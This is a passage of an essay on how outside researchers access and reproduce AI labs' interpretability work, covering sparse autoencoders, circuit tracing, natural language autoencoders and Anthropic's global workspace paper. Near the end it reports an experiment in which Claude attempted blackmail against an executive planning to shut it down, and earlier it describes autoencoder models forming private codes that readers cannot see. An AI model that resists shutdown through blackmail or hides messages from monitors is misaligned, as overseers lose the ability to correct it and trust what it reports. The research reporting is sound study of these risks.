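*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) measured computation instead of size. From 650 notable models, it examined the quarter that used the most computation for their time. Academic labs built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams entirely from industry built 81% in 2022. This is lower than the 96% in *Science*, partly because it covers a broader group of models.

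The difference is smaller in ordinary research. In 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as academic teams' on average, and about 30% of them had better equipment than the best academic team. But some companies' teams had no more computing power than a typical university team. Access also varied widely within each group. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) reports that 62% of the researchers surveyed had fewer than eight GPUs, while 2.2% had at least 1,000.

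Spending by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta has since grown to a total of $380 billion in 2025 and an expected $650 billion in 2026, according to *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, a March 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders. Most of this pays for data centers that serve customers, so the totals are a poor measure of research budgets.

The essay's figures on researchers are more relevant. In a model based on nearly seven million papers, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry the next year as researchers with average citations who were ten years in. Companies that let researchers publish can also hire them for about 20% less, which gives labs a financial reason to release research even when they gain nothing else from it.

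These studies mostly describe who can build large models. Studying a finished model takes much less computing power, and Besiroglu and colleagues saw academics shifting toward that work. Google released BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying it or related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. The shortage of engineers is harder to overcome, because running a large cluster is a specialized job and PhD students in machine learning often work alone or in small teams.

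### What narrowed the gap

Open-weight models helped most, because without them outside researchers would have had no large models to study. Gemma Scope then spared these researchers the cost of training their own autoencoders. DeepMind's team released it because that cost was limiting research outside industry, and because researchers found it hard to build on results from closed models.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* extended the collection to every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The company stored about 110 petabytes of data for it, roughly five times as much as for the first version. The release covers every layer of the base models and the versions trained for chat, and includes tools for tracing computations across several layers. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team had turned to other work but hoped others would find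 the tools useful.

*NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a different solution, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation funds. Researchers write an experiment with free software called NNsight, and NDIF runs it on shared computers that already hold the model. This lets students read or change the activations of models too large for their university's machines. After Anthropic published its work on Claude 3 Sonnet, one commenter on *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* compared the task ahead to the Human Genome Project, which was too expensive for anyone to do alone, and suggested that researchers join in supporting NDIF. But NDIF gives access only to open-weight models.

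Some outsiders have worked inside companies instead. An independent researcher visiting Goodfire contributed to the company's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, which presented free autoencoders for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1. Goodfire has also announced a fellowship program for interpretability research. Such visits give a few people access to engineers and equipment, but the company chooses whom to invite.

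### Restrictions on using the newest models

In June 2026, a dispute began over access to AI models as research assistants when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against helping people build frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original description of the safeguards, which said they would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on such requests. Users would not know when this happened.

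Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company did not want to speed up other developers who might lack comparable safety measures. Anthropic already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that this ban was hard to enforce because so many AI researchers use Claude to write code.

Researchers objected immediately. Fortune (2026) reported that Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the nonprofit Fast.ai, argued for nearly the opposite rule, under which the lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research while everyone else could. Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff", according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Two days after the release, it replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible one. Claude's apps then passed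 these requests to an older model and told the user, while software that called Fable directly received a refusal and the reason for it.

In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert still objected that the secrecy had damaged trust in Anthropic more than an open restriction would have. He wanted academics and nonprofit researchers to have access without the safeguards, because science depends on many independent people judging one another's ideas.

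Anthropic said the restriction targeted work such as designing AI chips and the systems that train large models, and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. But one of Lambert's readers reported triggering it with a question about an obscure 2012 reinforcement learning paper. This is a single anecdote, although Anthropic acknowledged that its new safeguards needed to become more precise.

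The dispute came far too late to explain the influence of Anthropic's earlier papers. It could matter more in future, as AI does a larger share of research. Anthropic's staff had used the underlying model extensively before the public got the restricted version.

### Which results needed special access?

If access explains the labs' influence, their most influential work should be work that outsiders could not have done.

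| Work | What the experiments needed | Could outsiders have done it then? |
|---|---|---|
| *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) | Tiny networks and artificial data | Yes |
| *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) | Mostly small models, plus six larger ones saved during training | Yes for the small models; much harder for the large ones |
| *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) | GPT-2's public weights and heavy use of GPT-4 | Yes, on a smaller scale |
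| *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) | A one-layer model and 8 billion activation vectors | Yes |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) | Pairs of weak and strong models, including GPT-4 | Yes, but not with GPT-4 |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) | The activations of Claude 3 Sonnet | No |

"Toy Models of Superposition" is the clearest example of research that didn't require frontier models or much computing power, since a student could have trained its toy networks on a laptop. The strongest evidence for induction heads also came from small models, which a university could have trained.

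*Towards Monosemanticity* also took relatively little computation, despite its 8 billion activation vectors. Anthropic mainly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. By the formula above, training that dictionary took less than a hundredth of the computation needed for the Gemma dictionary. Cunningham's group had already published a similar result.

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, did depend on access to the model. A commenter on Casper's *EIS XIII* (2024), a critical response to the paper, wrote that independent researchers could run some of the missing tests themselves, but "they can't run the scaling experiment". In the discussion of *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, two readers agreed that the paper's contribution was mainly scale, and one had noticed few new methods. Outsiders could have used those methods on a large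 open-weight model, as Goodfire later did, but could not have tested them on a product that Anthropic was selling.

Access to closed models therefore explains little about where the most widely reused ideas came from, but much more about who could show that those ideas applied to commercial models. At the start, the companies' staff may have mattered more than access. Anthropic could pay a team to spend months on toy models with no product or thesis due, and nobody at a university had done the superposition experiments first, although they cost almost nothing.

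Exclusive access also doesn't rule out an effect of the company's name. Readers could train the toy model themselves if they doubted the results, but for the features in Claude 3 Sonnet they could only examine Anthropic's examples and had to trust the company that these came from the model as described.

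## Could outsiders reproduce what the labs reported?

Outsiders have reproduced much of the labs' best-known interpretability work, but usually in a different model. A researcher without the weights of a closed model such as Claude can only look for the same effect in an open-weight model, which is a different test. If the effect appears there, it is probably common to many language models. If it does not, the open model may be too small, the researcher may have made a mistake, or the lab may have been wrong.

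### Induction heads and TransformerLens

Nanda released the first version of TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving Anthropic. Researchers use it to load an open-weight model, record its activations and change them partway through a run. It gives matching parts of different models the same names, so an experiment written for GPT-2 often needs only small changes to run on another model.

Anthropic did not release the large models from its induction heads paper, so the outside evidence comes from other models. Bansal and colleagues' study of a larger open model appeared about 16 months after Anthropic's paper. EleutherAI's Pythia models come with 154 snapshots from training, which let outsiders watch the heads form. By 2025, nobody seriously doubted that induction heads exist, and Yin and Steinhardt disputed only how much they explain.

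### Sparse autoencoders

Nanda also reproduced *Towards Monosemanticity*, about three weeks after Anthropic published it. Nanda's write-up, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), came with training code, trained autoencoders and a tutorial. Nanda used a different one-layer model, with 2,048 neurons instead of 512. Six of the first eight ordinary features Nanda looked at seemed to make sense.

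Nanda's replication differed from Anthropic's results in how often features activated. About 60% of his features activated on fewer than one token in 10,000, compared with about 11% in Anthropic's main dictionary. Nanda suspected that his simpler method of resetting idle features caused the difference, but was not sure. These rare features contributed almost nothing, and nearly all of them responded to the same direction in the activations. The same direction appeared in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start. Anthropic credited Nanda with this observation and followed it up in a note on "dying features" in *Circuits Updates*.

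In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a member of Cunningham's group described the group's project and Anthropic's as "a form of replication", because neither team had expected the other's work. The teams had also studied different parts of their models, which makes the agreement between their results more informative.

Anthropic helped some of the people who built on its work. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* came out of the winter 2023–24 MATS program, with Nanda and Conmy as mentors. It credits advice from Anthropic and others with speeding up training.

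EleutherAI instead used OpenAI's method. In the summer of 2024, it released free software for training TopK autoencoders and trained some for open models such as Llama 3 8B. In early 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI reported that when they trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starts, only about 30% of the features in one dictionary of about 131,000 reappeared. Some features may be robust even if most of a dictionary depends on chance, so this result does not contradict Anthropic's finding that its Arabic feature recurred in a second model.

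These early reproductions mostly repeated Anthropic's own test of whether the features made sense to a human reader. Nobody had yet compared the features with simpler probes on practical tasks, so the reproductions could not show that the probes would do better.

### How circuit tracing works

An autoencoder shows which features are active but not how they affect one another. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing, which maps how a model gets from a prompt to a particular output. One developed the method on an 18-layer model, and the other applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The procedure has five steps:

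1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. At each layer, it reads the input to the MLP and turns it into a few active features. It uses these features to predict the output of that MLP and of every later one.
2. Put the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLPs. This gives a "replacement model", which does roughly the same job with features that people can try to interpret.
3. Correct the replacement model for one prompt. Add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes", and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected model now gives exactly the original output.
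4. Calculate how much each node contributes to the ones after it.
5. Remove the nodes that hardly affect the output, then change some of the remaining features in the original model to see whether it responds as the graph predicts.

Step 4 is simple because attention no longer varies. The input to a feature t is just a sum over the earlier nodes s:

input to t = Σ (strength of s × weight from s to t) + constant

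Each term in the sum becomes an arrow in an "attribution graph". Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. If a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 2 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 1.5, "Dallas" contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the input of "Texas". If everything else contributes 0.5, the graph shows "Texas" depending mainly on "Dallas". "Texas" may then have a strong arrow to a feature that makes the model say "Austin".

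Error nodes affect the output but have no interpretation, so a graph that relies on them heavily explains little. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also cannot explain why an attention head attended to particular tokens.

### Testing circuit tracing on open models

Nobody outside Anthropic could redo the work on Haiku, but tools for other models came quickly. On May 29, two months after the papers, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library. Participants in the company's fellowship program had led the work, together with Decode Research. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, let people make graphs without installing anything. The library at first supported two small open models, one with transcoders from DeepMind's Gemma Scope. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), a paper about the library at that year's BlackboxNLP workshop,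 reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

Goodfire wrote its own version and tried it on a mechanism that researchers already partly understood. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The correct ending is a number greater than 11, and Hanna's group found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

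For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features. When the transcoder replaced all of GPT-2's MLPs, the model still picked its usual next token about 59% of the time, in line with Anthropic's results. The graph for the 1711 prompt showed information flowing from the "11" to the end of the sentence. Several of the most influential features promoted larger numbers, and Goodfire found them without the laborious experiments that Hanna's group had needed.

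But Goodfire's results were messier. The most influential feature for the answer "18" mostly promoted numbers above 60 regardless of the first year, so it could favor 62 after 1790. Another affected the answer only when the first year ended in 11, more like an entry in a lookup table than a general rule. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task, and a fourth promoted small numbers when larger ones were correct.

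Goodfire could not say how many of these differences came from GPT-2 and how many from the transcoder. Its researchers had chosen features using only one prompt, whereas Hanna's group had combined many. Goodfire suggested that averaging over more prompts might remove some of the distracting features. The test confirmed that circuit tracing finds relevant features, but not that it recovers the mechanism the earlier study described.

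On August 6, 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint assessment. EleutherAI had by then written a separate library called Attribute. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported that the various versions had reproduced many of the original findings. Gemma 2 2B activated "Texas" features as an intermediate step between "Dallas" and "Austin", although it also used shortcuts directly from one to the other. A small Llama model had features for clause boundaries, and changing them altered how it continued an ambiguous sentence.

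The assessment also acknowledged problems. Small models do less interesting things than Haiku, and the work of extending the tools to larger ones was unfinished. In many cases, there were too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. Each graph covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general.

The researchers' most worrying example also concerned addition. Other work suggested that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a kind of trigonometry, but the graphs showed features for particular combinations of numbers. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. A graph may therefore predict a model's answer correctly and still misrepresent how the model organizes information.

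Two of the assessment's lead authors, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, had also led the original papers. That made it easier to get the technical details right, but it also meant the assessment was not fully independent. Other people have since changed the method considerably. Neuronpedia now hosts a version by the group OpenMOSS that also traces attention, in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, from ICML 2026, questions whether circuit tracing needs learned features. It reports that ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and that about 100 of them were enough to control a model's behavior on a standard grammar test.

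Using the tools took few resources, but extending them took more. Storing the activations for a billion tokens from every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model takes over 130 terabytes. EleutherAI therefore released training software designed for people with few GPUs. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* listed the software alongside free transcoders for two models.

### Natural language autoencoders

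Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of features with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The "verbalizer" reads the activations h at one token and writes a short explanation z. The "reconstructor" sees only the explanation and tries to recover the activations. Training reduces the average of

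‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The idea is that an explanation must contain real information if another model can rebuild the activations from it. The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so for readability Anthropic first trained both models on summaries written by Claude. The finished NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the NLA explanations suggested that the model had classed the user as a Russian speaker. Anthropic then found training examples in which the question had been translated but the answer had not. These examples are good evidence for the explanations, but only Anthropic could search the training data for them.

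The paper also warned that NLA explanations often contain made-up claims. The explanations were more reliable about the theme of a text than about names or quotations. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when the user had asked for odd ones, because its instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers. Anthropic reported that this experiment did not seem to work through the public version of the model, so outsiders could not reliably reproduce the behavior that the explanations were supposed to explain.

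Anthropic released its training code and finished NLAs for several open models on the day of publication, May 7, so outsiders could test some of the same NLAs as the company or train new ones. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the main training stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, which costs about $1,700 at $3 per chip-hour. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) describes an outside group's reruns, which read activations from the same places as the original code.

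The first critical audit, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), came in July. It tested the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time in the NLA's output into a false one. If the reconstructor needed the claim, its reconstruction should have gotten worse, but this happened for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The NLA could therefore score well while getting most of the details wrong. The true share of claims the reconstructor needed is probably higher, because the test is not very sensitive. In a related check using a topic that the activations were known to contain, the test detected the topic only 28% of the time.

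Dingeto also looked for private codes, in which a false phrase serves as a signal between the two models for something else. Anthropic had found little sign of these, since paraphrasing its explanations or translating them into French barely worsened the reconstruction. Paraphrasing also did little harm to the Qwen NLA's reconstruction. But in an artificial setting where the truth was known exactly, codes appeared in all five runs of the standard training.

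Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether someone reading an explanation could tell a true account of a conversation from a false one. Scores were scaled so that a reader with the wrong explanation would get 0% and a perfect reader 100%. Readers given explanations from the Qwen natural language autoencoder (NLA) scored 58% to 74% at picking out the right conversation. An AI judge scored only 12% when it had to pick the true account from close variants with one or two false details, and about 25% with explanations from a Gemma NLA. The same judge scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

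*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) made the same distinction on philosophical grounds. A sentence can identify an activation and still describe it wrongly, much as "the man with the martini" can pick out a guest who is drinking water.

An NLA would be most useful if it revealed something that the conversation did not. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested this by using NLAs and two other tools for reading activations to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would change a model's everyday behavior. None of the three improved on predictions from the transcript alone. The same kinds of tools did clearly help with models that researchers had trained to hide something. This agrees with Anthropic's own result, in which AI agents with an NLA were better at finding the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model.

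The most favorable later results come from Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and asked the model to guess facts such as a writer's native language. Under almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen did better with the NLA's explanations than with the text itself. They also reduced the number of false claims. Anthropic had reported that explanations become more informative as training continues, but in these tests some abilities stopped improving or got worse after the first fifth of training. The study is not independent, because Mossing is a co-author of the original paper and Bazzani was an Anthropic fellow.

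All these tests used open models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, or models that outsiders could at least run. Anthropic can reply that its NLA for Opus 4.6 is better, and nobody outside the company can check that claim.

### Reproduction as a substitute for review

| Lab claim | Outside test | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Bansal and colleagues, on a larger open model | About 16 months | Confirmed; others later narrowed it |
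| *Towards Monosemanticity* | Nanda, on another one-layer model | About three weeks | Mostly confirmed, with many more idle features |
| Circuit tracing | Several groups, on small open models | About four months | Many findings confirmed; some mechanisms looked different |
| NLAs | Dingeto, on an NLA that Anthropic had released | About two months | Good reconstruction, but few specific claims mattered to it |

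Reproduction has been good at finding errors and limits. NeurIPS reviewers don't have to run a paper's experiments, and Nanda, Goodfire and Dingeto all found things that appear only when someone does. Reproduction has also been a good test of whether results generalize, partly by accident, because the weights were closed and people had to try other models.

How quickly outsiders can check a result depends on how much work it takes. Nanda needed three weeks for a one-layer model, while the joint assessment of circuit tracing took about as long as a NeurIPS decision and still covered only small models. No one assigns this work. People choose claims that interest them and that the lab has made easy to test, so a dull or badly documented result may never be checked. Several of the people who did the checking had been Anthropic employees or fellows.

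Outside reproduction cannot help verify claims about one closed model, such as an explanation of why Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. Ordinary peer review would not do much better, because reviewers have no access to Claude's weights or training data either. They could only ask Anthropic for more evidence or a more cautious conclusion.

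## What have labs put in the place of reviewers?

Anthropic has sometimes asked outside experts to criticize a paper and then posted their signed responses beside it, a practice called invited commentary. Distill's Circuits thread had allowed similar commentary. In July 2026, seven experts responded to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which reported that Claude has something like the "global workspace" that one theory uses to explain conscious thought in people.

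According to this theory, many specialized processes in the brain work in parallel without our awareness. We become conscious of a piece of information when it enters a small shared space, where other processes, including speech, can use it. Philosophers call this availability access consciousness and distinguish it from phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences that feel like something. Gurnee and colleagues made claims only about access consciousness.

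### How the Jacobian lens works

People can usually put their conscious thoughts into words, so the team looked for activations that make Claude more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change to the activations at one layer would change the activations at the final layer, for the same token and all later ones. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. The team averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts to get one matrix J for each layer. To read the activations h at that layer, they calculated

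scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here norm rescales the numbers, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that h would, on average, lead the model to output.

The averaging matters because effects that vary between texts can cancel out. Suppose a push in one direction changes the score for "spider" by 3, 1 and 2 in three different texts. The average is 2, so the lens links that direction to "spider". A push in another direction changes the score by 6, −4 and −2. This direction has the larger effect in the first text, but its average is 0, so the lens doesn't link it to "spider".

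Leaving out J gives the older logit lens, which works well in late layers but less well in earlier ones, where the model represents information differently.

Only about 25 of these word directions are noticeably active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of the activations that such a small set can describe. They argue that Claude can report what is in the J-space, change it on request, reason with it and use the same contents for many tasks, while most routine processing bypasses it.

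### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether Claude reasons with the J-space, the team gave it the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured the strength of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and swapped the two strengths. They left the rest of the activations unchanged, and Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

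Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that Claude identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number, rather than the swap working just because the "ant" direction already contains some of "6".

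In a second experiment, the team gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the language was French when asked to name it, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when the team inserted a French sentence. Results were similar across eight passages in different languages. This is the best evidence that the J-space has a specific role, because Claude needs to know the language for all four tasks but depended on the J-space for only two.

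A third set of swaps worked less often. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes how swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Across 192 swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer came first only 76 times, or 101 times when the team doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and numbers worst. These figures appear in the full paper but not in the summary.

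### The commentary that changed the paper

Two of the seven commentators, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, are neuroscientists who helped develop the brain theory behind the paper. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that they discussed the work with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey over several rounds in May and June, while the report was still changing, "partly in response to our queries". They kept the criticisms from their first draft and used italics to mark where they discussed later findings.

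Their first draft objected that Anthropic had not shown "ignition". In the brain, information is supposed to enter the workspace suddenly and completely, rather than by degrees. The paper now includes a test of this. The team took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and ended them with an artificial mixture of two country names:

input = (1 − α) × country B + α × country A

As the team raised α from 0 to 1, activations in the early layers moved smoothly from B to A. In layers from about 38% of the way through the network onward, they stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other.

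This fits the theory but is weak evidence that the J-space is special, because the full activations made the same jump, though somewhat later. Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier work by Janiak and colleagues that found similar sharp boundaries in the middle layers of models.

Dehaene and Naccache had also pointed out that 25 active concepts seemed high, since human working memory is usually estimated to hold three or four items. In a later analysis, the team had Claude read lists of unrelated words. Only about six of the words were in the J-space at a time, and one or two in any single layer.

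Another new experiment adapted a test that psychologists use to study conscious control. Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, and then had to name either the implied country or a different one. When the team removed "France" from the early part of the J-space, Claude could still name France when asked for the implied country. But when asked for a different country, it said "France" about five times as often as it did without the removal.

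A good journal referee might have asked for the same experiments. Dehaene and Naccache were unusually well qualified to suggest them, but they also had a stake in the result, which they called "a landmark in consciousness research". Dehaene acknowledged using Claude Opus 4.8 to help write the first draft of their commentary. The two researchers still thought it unclear whether the J-space's limits resemble those of the human workspace. They proposed further tests, including one that doctors use with unresponsive patients.

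### Doubts about a single workspace

Patrick Butlin, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, wrote the second commentary with Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they separated three claims, each stronger than the one before:

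1. Claude can report and reason with some of its representations but not others.
2. Those representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
3. The stream works like the workspace in the brain theory, which connects separate modules and sends the same information to all of them.

They found strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. The third claim requires modules, and Anthropic had said it had no evidence of clearly separate ones. They did not object to the term "global workspace" but worried that many readers would take it to mean a single piece of machinery.

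One of their reasons is that the lens selects directions with large effects on later output, so it is not very surprising that those directions also strongly affect the rest of the network. Each direction could do so through a different mechanism. The team had found attention heads that seemed to specialize in passing on J-space contents, but it reported averages, which would look much the same if each head passed on only a fragment of them.

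The lens also misses concepts that have no single token, such as "sheepdog", so counting active tokens may give the wrong capacity. Butlin and colleagues still considered the paper the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models from mechanistic interpretability, though they remained very uncertain about phenomenal consciousness.

### Nanda's partial reproduction

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, wrote the third commentary and later shared it on a forum as *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. Nanda judged four claims separately:

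| Claim | Nanda's judgment |
|---|---|
| Models store intermediate steps of their reasoning in a shared "cognitive space" | Persuaded, but not of every detail |
| The Jacobian lens can read this space, and does so better than the logit lens | Persuaded |
| The lens is useful for investigating a model's behavior | Somewhat persuaded |
| The space is analogous to a global workspace | No strong opinion; the least interesting claim |

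The paper also did little to change Nanda's mind about whether models are conscious or have moral significance.

Anthropic had shared a draft early enough for Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to build a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Nanda reported that they had reproduced the core claims, but the detailed results were mixed. The lens worked for multilingual tasks and for recognizing misspelled words. Swapping concepts only weakly affected Qwen's answers about what it was thinking of, and asking Qwen to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. The tests of rhyme planning and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the experiments or because Qwen is a weaker model.

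Questions like the one about the spider seemed to work at first, but swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. "France" and "Paris" may have such similar directions that swapping one partly swaps the other, which would explain the result even if the model used no intermediate step. Nanda suspected that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy for a proper test.

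Nanda had found Anthropic's experiments on multi-step reasoning especially convincing, but the reproduction in Qwen gave them the least support. The reproduction therefore supports the lens as a tool better than it supports the paper's account of silent reasoning. Summaries can easily omit such qualifications. For example, Mowshowitz's roundup of reactions, *No Space Like J-Space* (2026), says that "DeepMind managed to replicate the results in an open model".

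Nanda also questioned an experiment on blackmail. In a fictional scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down. After Gurnee and colleagues removed words such as "fake" and "fictional" from the model's J-space, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. They concluded that Claude had behaved well partly because it recognized the test. Nanda expected some real effect but pointed out a confound. Removing those words from J-space also makes Claude less likely to write them, and what it writes affects what it does next.

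### Critics whom Anthropic did not invite

The harshest criticism came from Erik Hoel, a consciousness researcher who was not among the commentators. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), he argues that the method assumes its conclusion. The lens picks out whatever affects later output, so it measures how reportable information is. If a theory equates conscious information with reportable information, and researchers use reports to decide what is conscious, no experiment could prove the theory wrong.

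Gurnee and colleagues had acknowledged part of this, writing that they expected a link between the lens and verbal report "by construction". But the lens does not guarantee the other findings. The J-space could have played no part in reasoning, or the Spanish swap could have changed the language Claude wrote in. Hoel anticipates this point, arguing that reportable information would naturally also be useful for reasoning. That is plausible, but it does not predict which tasks the swap will not affect. The objection is strongest against treating the results as evidence of consciousness. Hoel considers the paper interesting as a study of reportability and its possible use in multi-step reasoning.

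Hoel also found a prediction that could fail, about how the layers are organized. Anthropic compared J-space directions across the layers of Sonnet 4.5 and found three sharp blocks, with the workspace in the middle. Someone at the AI company Prime Intellect then ran a similar analysis on open models, apparently with Anthropic's code, and the sharp blocks did not appear. Hoel warned that this was an early result and not an exact replication. The result agrees with Nanda's finding of four or five less distinct bands in Qwen. Gurnee and colleagues had mentioned that the transitions were more gradual in some models, and that analyzing only a sample of layers had made them look sharper than they were. They also called their choice of where the workspace ends "somewhat post-hoc".

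Hoel complained that Anthropic had not released enough detail to repeat the study fully. Anthropic did release code for the main methods, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on open models. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. So outsiders can check the method but cannot check Anthropic's findings about Claude or find out how Sonnet's design might have produced the three blocks.

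Others objected to the framing. A commenter on Hoel's essay, who identified as an AI researcher, called the paper a standard interpretability result. The commenter thought the comparison with the brain predicted nothing new, because any network that reasons in steps would benefit from storing intermediate results in a form that many of its parts can read. Nanda, who had already expected models to have such a space, was slightly less critical, writing that the workspace hypothesis seemed to make useful predictions but that it was easy to read too much into such matches in hindsight.

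Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) counted more than 200 uses of the word "conscious" in the paper. Long, an invited commentator, called the paper exemplary but complained online that Anthropic's communications about its limitations gave the impression that the main doubt was whether any experiment could demonstrate consciousness. Long wrote that almost all the objections were actually about what the J-space does or whether workspace theory is right.

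### How this compares with a journal's review

DeepSeek's paper on R1 took the other route. Eight referees reviewed it for *Nature*, which also published their reports and DeepSeek's replies.

| | Anthropic's workspace paper | DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature* |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewers? | Anthropic | The journal's editors |
| Could anyone reject the paper? | No | Yes, the editors |
| Did reviewers sign their reports? | Yes, all of them | Only if they wished |
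| Can readers see the reports? | Yes | Yes |
| Could outsiders run the model? | Only through Anthropic's products | Yes, with the released weights |

According to *Nature*, DeepSeek toned down language that made R1 sound human and added information about its training data and safety in response to the referees. The referees also asked whether R1 had learned from the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that it had not deliberately copied those models' reasoning, but that the web pages used to train its base model could include text written by other AI systems. The referees could not inspect all of that data, so they had to take some of the answer on trust.

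Anthropic's commentators improved the evidence at least as much as ordinary reviewers usually do, and readers can see where they disagreed with the paper and with one another. But none could insist on a change. An editor who agreed with Butlin and colleagues might have asked for a title that did not state as fact that these representations "form a global workspace". A NeurIPS area chair could also have asked for a reviewer who doubted the theory itself. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* also publishes many responses with each main article, but it sends the article to referees first.

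Invited commentary also takes a lot of work, and few Anthropic papers receive this much commentary. Most lab posts rely on colleagues to check them before publication and on forum readers afterwards. A company's internal review is no substitute for peer review if the reviewers only decide whether a result is safe or commercially wise to release, because a paper with errors can still pass.

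## Has science trusted industrial laboratories' own publications before?

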